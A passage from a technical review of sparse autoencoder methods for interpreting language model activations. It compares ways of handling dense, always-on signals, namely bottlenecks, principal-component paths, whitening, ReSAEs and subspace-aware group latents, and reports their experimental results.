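The subspaces might also differ in a way that favors Deng and colleagues' interpretation. If 23 of the 24 directions were the same and the last was unrelated, the average squared cosine would still be 96%. The last direction could be an outlier dimension that has modest variance but that later layers rely on heavily, much as PC2 of GPT-2 had little variance but a large effect. A regression on the SAE's error could find such a direction even if PCA missed it.

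Replacing the removed coefficients with typical values, instead of deleting them, would help distinguish these explanations. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1 in Gemma 2 2B with its average at the same position in the text, the loss hardly changed. So some of the factor of 2.8 for the top principal components may come from losing constant values at the first token, if the evaluation included that token. Making the same replacement in the scaffold would show how much of the factor of 7.5 comes from information that varies between texts.

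The fall in topic classification to chance can show that topic information is confined to the scaffold only if the classifier was refitted after the removal. We would expect a classifier trained before the removal to fall to chance anyway, because the new activations are unlike any in its training data. If many sparse latents also encode topic, as the last row of the table suggests, a refitted classifier should still do well on the remaining 2,280 dimensions.

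### What else the bottleneck takes

The bottleneck learns whichever directions reduce the error most, and these can include frequent sparse features as well as signals that are always on. The SynthSAEBench data contain no always-on signals, but their most frequent feature has a variance of about 6, compared with about 0.25 for a feature of similar strength that fires on 1% of tokens. A rank-24 bottleneck trained on these data would probably absorb most of the 15 or so features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. The number of dense latents would then fall sharply, as it did in Gemma 2 2B, even though every absorbed feature is off on most tokens. An 84% reduction is therefore weak evidence that the absorbed component is dense.

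Most sparse features would lose little to the bottleneck, because a direction unrelated to it has only about 1% of its squared length in a 24-dimensional subspace of Gemma 2 2B. Features that share a common component would lose more. In the earlier example, 2,000 sparse features each had a cosine of 0.5 with a direction $u$. If the SAE can't activate enough latents to code every active feature, passing the coefficient along $u$ through the bottleneck reduces the error. The decoder columns must then omit their parts along $u$, or the reconstruction would count those parts twice. Each column therefore has a cosine of 0.87 with the true feature, and steering the model with it would leave out part of the feature's effect.

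A topic signal may be active throughout a text, like the context-binding directions at this layer, or it may be a sum of features for legal terms, medical terms and so on. The bottleneck treats both the same way, so the topic result could reflect either kind of loss.

Separating out the dense part also leaves it mostly unexplained. As with the columns of $U$, the data do not determine the bottleneck's axes, so its 24 coefficients have no individual meaning. An explanation of the model that used only the remaining latents would omit the component whose removal did the most damage. But keeping that component in one place makes it easier to study. Researchers could apply the tests of Sun and colleagues for position or entropy to the whole subspace, for example by measuring how well a regression on all 24 coefficients predicts position in a sentence.

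### Removing or shrinking principal components

A simpler method chooses the separate path before training. Delisle and Tan compute PC1 from the centered activations, subtract each activation's component along it, train a TopK SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the SAE's output. With $v_1$ as the unit vector along PC1 and $\mu$ as the mean activation, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + v_1v_1^\top(x-\mu) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,f\big((I - v_1v_1^\top)(x-\mu)\big).$$

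This is a rank-one bottleneck with fixed weights. Its effect is largest in models with massive activations. On tokens with these activations, a standard SAE for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions at least slightly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for the rest of the activation.

The standard SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, so the overall figure does not show the problem. Giving PC1 its own path reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The important latents also became much more reproducible. In models where PC1 had caused problems, the share of the 50 most important latents with a close match in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

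Other measures improved less. Sparse probing accuracy, averaged over four tasks, changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Scores for automatically written explanations rose in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Reproducibility in Gemma 2 2B was already 87%, and the method raised it to 93.5%.

An L1 penalty can provide much of the gain in reproducibility without a separate path. The pairs of tilted latents described above need a total activation of $c/\cos\alpha$ to reconstruct a value of $c$, whereas one latent along PC1 needs only $c$. L1 penalizes the extra activation, but TopK does not. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of important latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. Part of the apparent conflict between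 dense signals and sparse dictionaries is therefore a weakness of the training objective.

Whitening changes the scale of the activations and leaves no component out of the SAE's input. PCA whitening with regularization computes

$$\tilde{x} = (\Lambda + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}V^\top(x-\mu),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the principal components, $\Lambda$ holds their variances, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps directions with almost no variance from being blown up. After whitening, most directions have a variance close to 1, so a strong dense coordinate no longer dominates the squared error. It is still non-zero on every token. By the earlier strength-against-threshold calculation, shrinking it makes its latents fire less often and leaves more of it uncoded. Whitening also shrinks sparse features that lie along the top components, for the same reason that it shrinks dense ones.

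On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan compared whitening with the PC1 path at 64 total coefficients. Whitening lowered the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, against 37.6% for the PC1 path. But it raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, because after whitening an error along PC1 counts no more in training than an error in any other direction. They also cite Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who found that whitening improved sparse probing for L1 and TopK SAEs even though it worsened reconstruction.

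### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, separate activations by when the information entered the residual stream. They choose several layers and fit a linear map with an offset from each chosen layer to the next. If $h_m$ is the activation at the $m$th chosen layer, the SAE for the next one trains on the residual

$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (M_m h_m + c_m).$$

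The reconstruction is the sum of the SAE's output and a linear prediction from the previous layer's reconstruction, so the SAE only needs to represent what that prediction misses.

This should remove many dense signals, since Sun and colleagues found that the dense subspace of Gemma 2 2B changes little from layer 10 to layer 22. But the map has full rank, so it also removes sparse features that an earlier layer computed and later layers left in place. A dense signal that first appears between two chosen layers stays in the residual. ReSAEs therefore separate old information from new. Poduval and colleagues don't report counts of dense latents, which would show how closely this matches a separation of dense signals from sparse ones.

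They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But ReSAEs damaged the model's predictions less when SAEs replaced activations at all four layers at once and each SAE received clean activations as input. With 320 active latents per layer, the loss with ReSAEs was 2.398, close to the original model's 2.260. When earlier replacements changed the inputs to later SAEs, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents per layer, and ReSAEs did better with 160 and 320. In Gemma 2 9B, with inputs changed in this way, the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs.

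The comparison favors ReSAEs in one respect, because their reconstruction of the fourth layer uses the latents of all four dictionaries. At 40 latents per layer, that gives them 160, whereas an ordinary SAE has 40. Results on feature quality were mixed. With 40 latents per layer, ReSAEs reached 87.9% on sparse probing with five latents, against 84.9% for ordinary SAEs, but they usually did worse at removing spurious correlations from a classifier. Poduval and colleagues did not test ReSAEs on planted features, and neither did Delisle and Tan in their main experiments with PC1.

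### Latents that are subspaces

Another option is to keep the dense signal in the dictionary but change what a latent is. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace single latents with groups of $r$ coordinates. Group $k$ has an encoder $E_k$ that produces $r$ signed numbers and a decoder $D_k$ with $r$ columns. On each token, the autoencoder keeps the $s$ groups whose vectors $E_kh$ are longest and sets the others to zero. Within an active group there is no pressure toward sparsity. The loss is

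$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k \|D_kE_k\|_*,$$

where the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which pushes a group to use fewer dimensions than it has available.

The design is meant for features that have several dimensions, such as the months, whose activations form a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that an ordinary dictionary has to break such a feature up when too few latents can be active. To rebuild every activation of length $t$ from a $d$-dimensional feature to within $\varepsilon$, using at most $k < d$ active latents, the dictionary needs at least

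$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the allowed error multiplies this bound by 32. With three active latents, it only doubles. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ directions is enough.

An L1 penalty favors extra directions even then. When the loss counts half the squared error, the penalty shrinks each of the $d$ coefficients by $\lambda$, leaving an error of $\lambda$ along every basis direction. The error along the diagonal is then $\lambda\sqrt{d}$, and activating a new latent in that direction lowers the loss because this error exceeds $\lambda$. This is why twelve latents do better than four in the theory section's example of a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud.

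For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six coordinates, with 20 groups active per token, and compared them with SAEs with the same number of decoder columns and 120 active latents. The groups were much better at identifying a member of a family, such as which weekday a text mentions (86.2% accuracy against 68.9% for the best SAE). They also had less than half the absorption, in which a concept's main latent doesn't activate because other latents represent the concept instead. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, as were their scores for automatically written explanations (83.2% against 86.3% to 88.4% for the SAEs).

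This is the only one of these methods with a reported test on planted structure. Dalili and Mahdavi generated activations from sparse features that each occupy a known subspace, then counted how many latents of a TopK SAE accounted for most of one feature's reconstruction. With 64 active latents per token, a 16-dimensional feature involved about 32 latents and a four-dimensional feature about eight, which is the two per dimension that antipodal pairs along perpendicular axes would give. When they halved the number of active latents to 32, the count for the 16-dimensional feature rose to 647, while the count for the four-dimensional one stayed near eight.

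If an always-on signal behaved the same way, a tight budget alone could reduce the number of dense latents by splitting the signal among hundreds of latents that fire less often.

The groups recovered the number of dimensions in each feature only approximately. With the nuclear-norm penalty, groups matched to eight-dimensional features used about 7.9 dimensions, but those matched to one-dimensional features still used 4.2, down from 7.1 without the penalty. So a group may contain several dimensions unrelated to the feature it matches.

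None of the planted features was always on. A group would represent an always-on signal more compactly than antipodal pairs do, but it would not greatly reduce the number of active latents needed. A 24-dimensional dense signal would take four groups of six, a fifth of the 20 active groups, and an ordinary SAE that coded all 24 coordinates would also use a fifth of its 120 active latents. The ordinary SAE can skip coordinates that happen to be small. A single Gaussian coordinate is within one standard deviation of zero on 68% of tokens, but a vector of six such coordinates has a length below that standard deviation on only 1.4%. The four groups would therefore stay active on nearly every token, including many on which an ordinary SAE would have used some of those active latents for sparse features.
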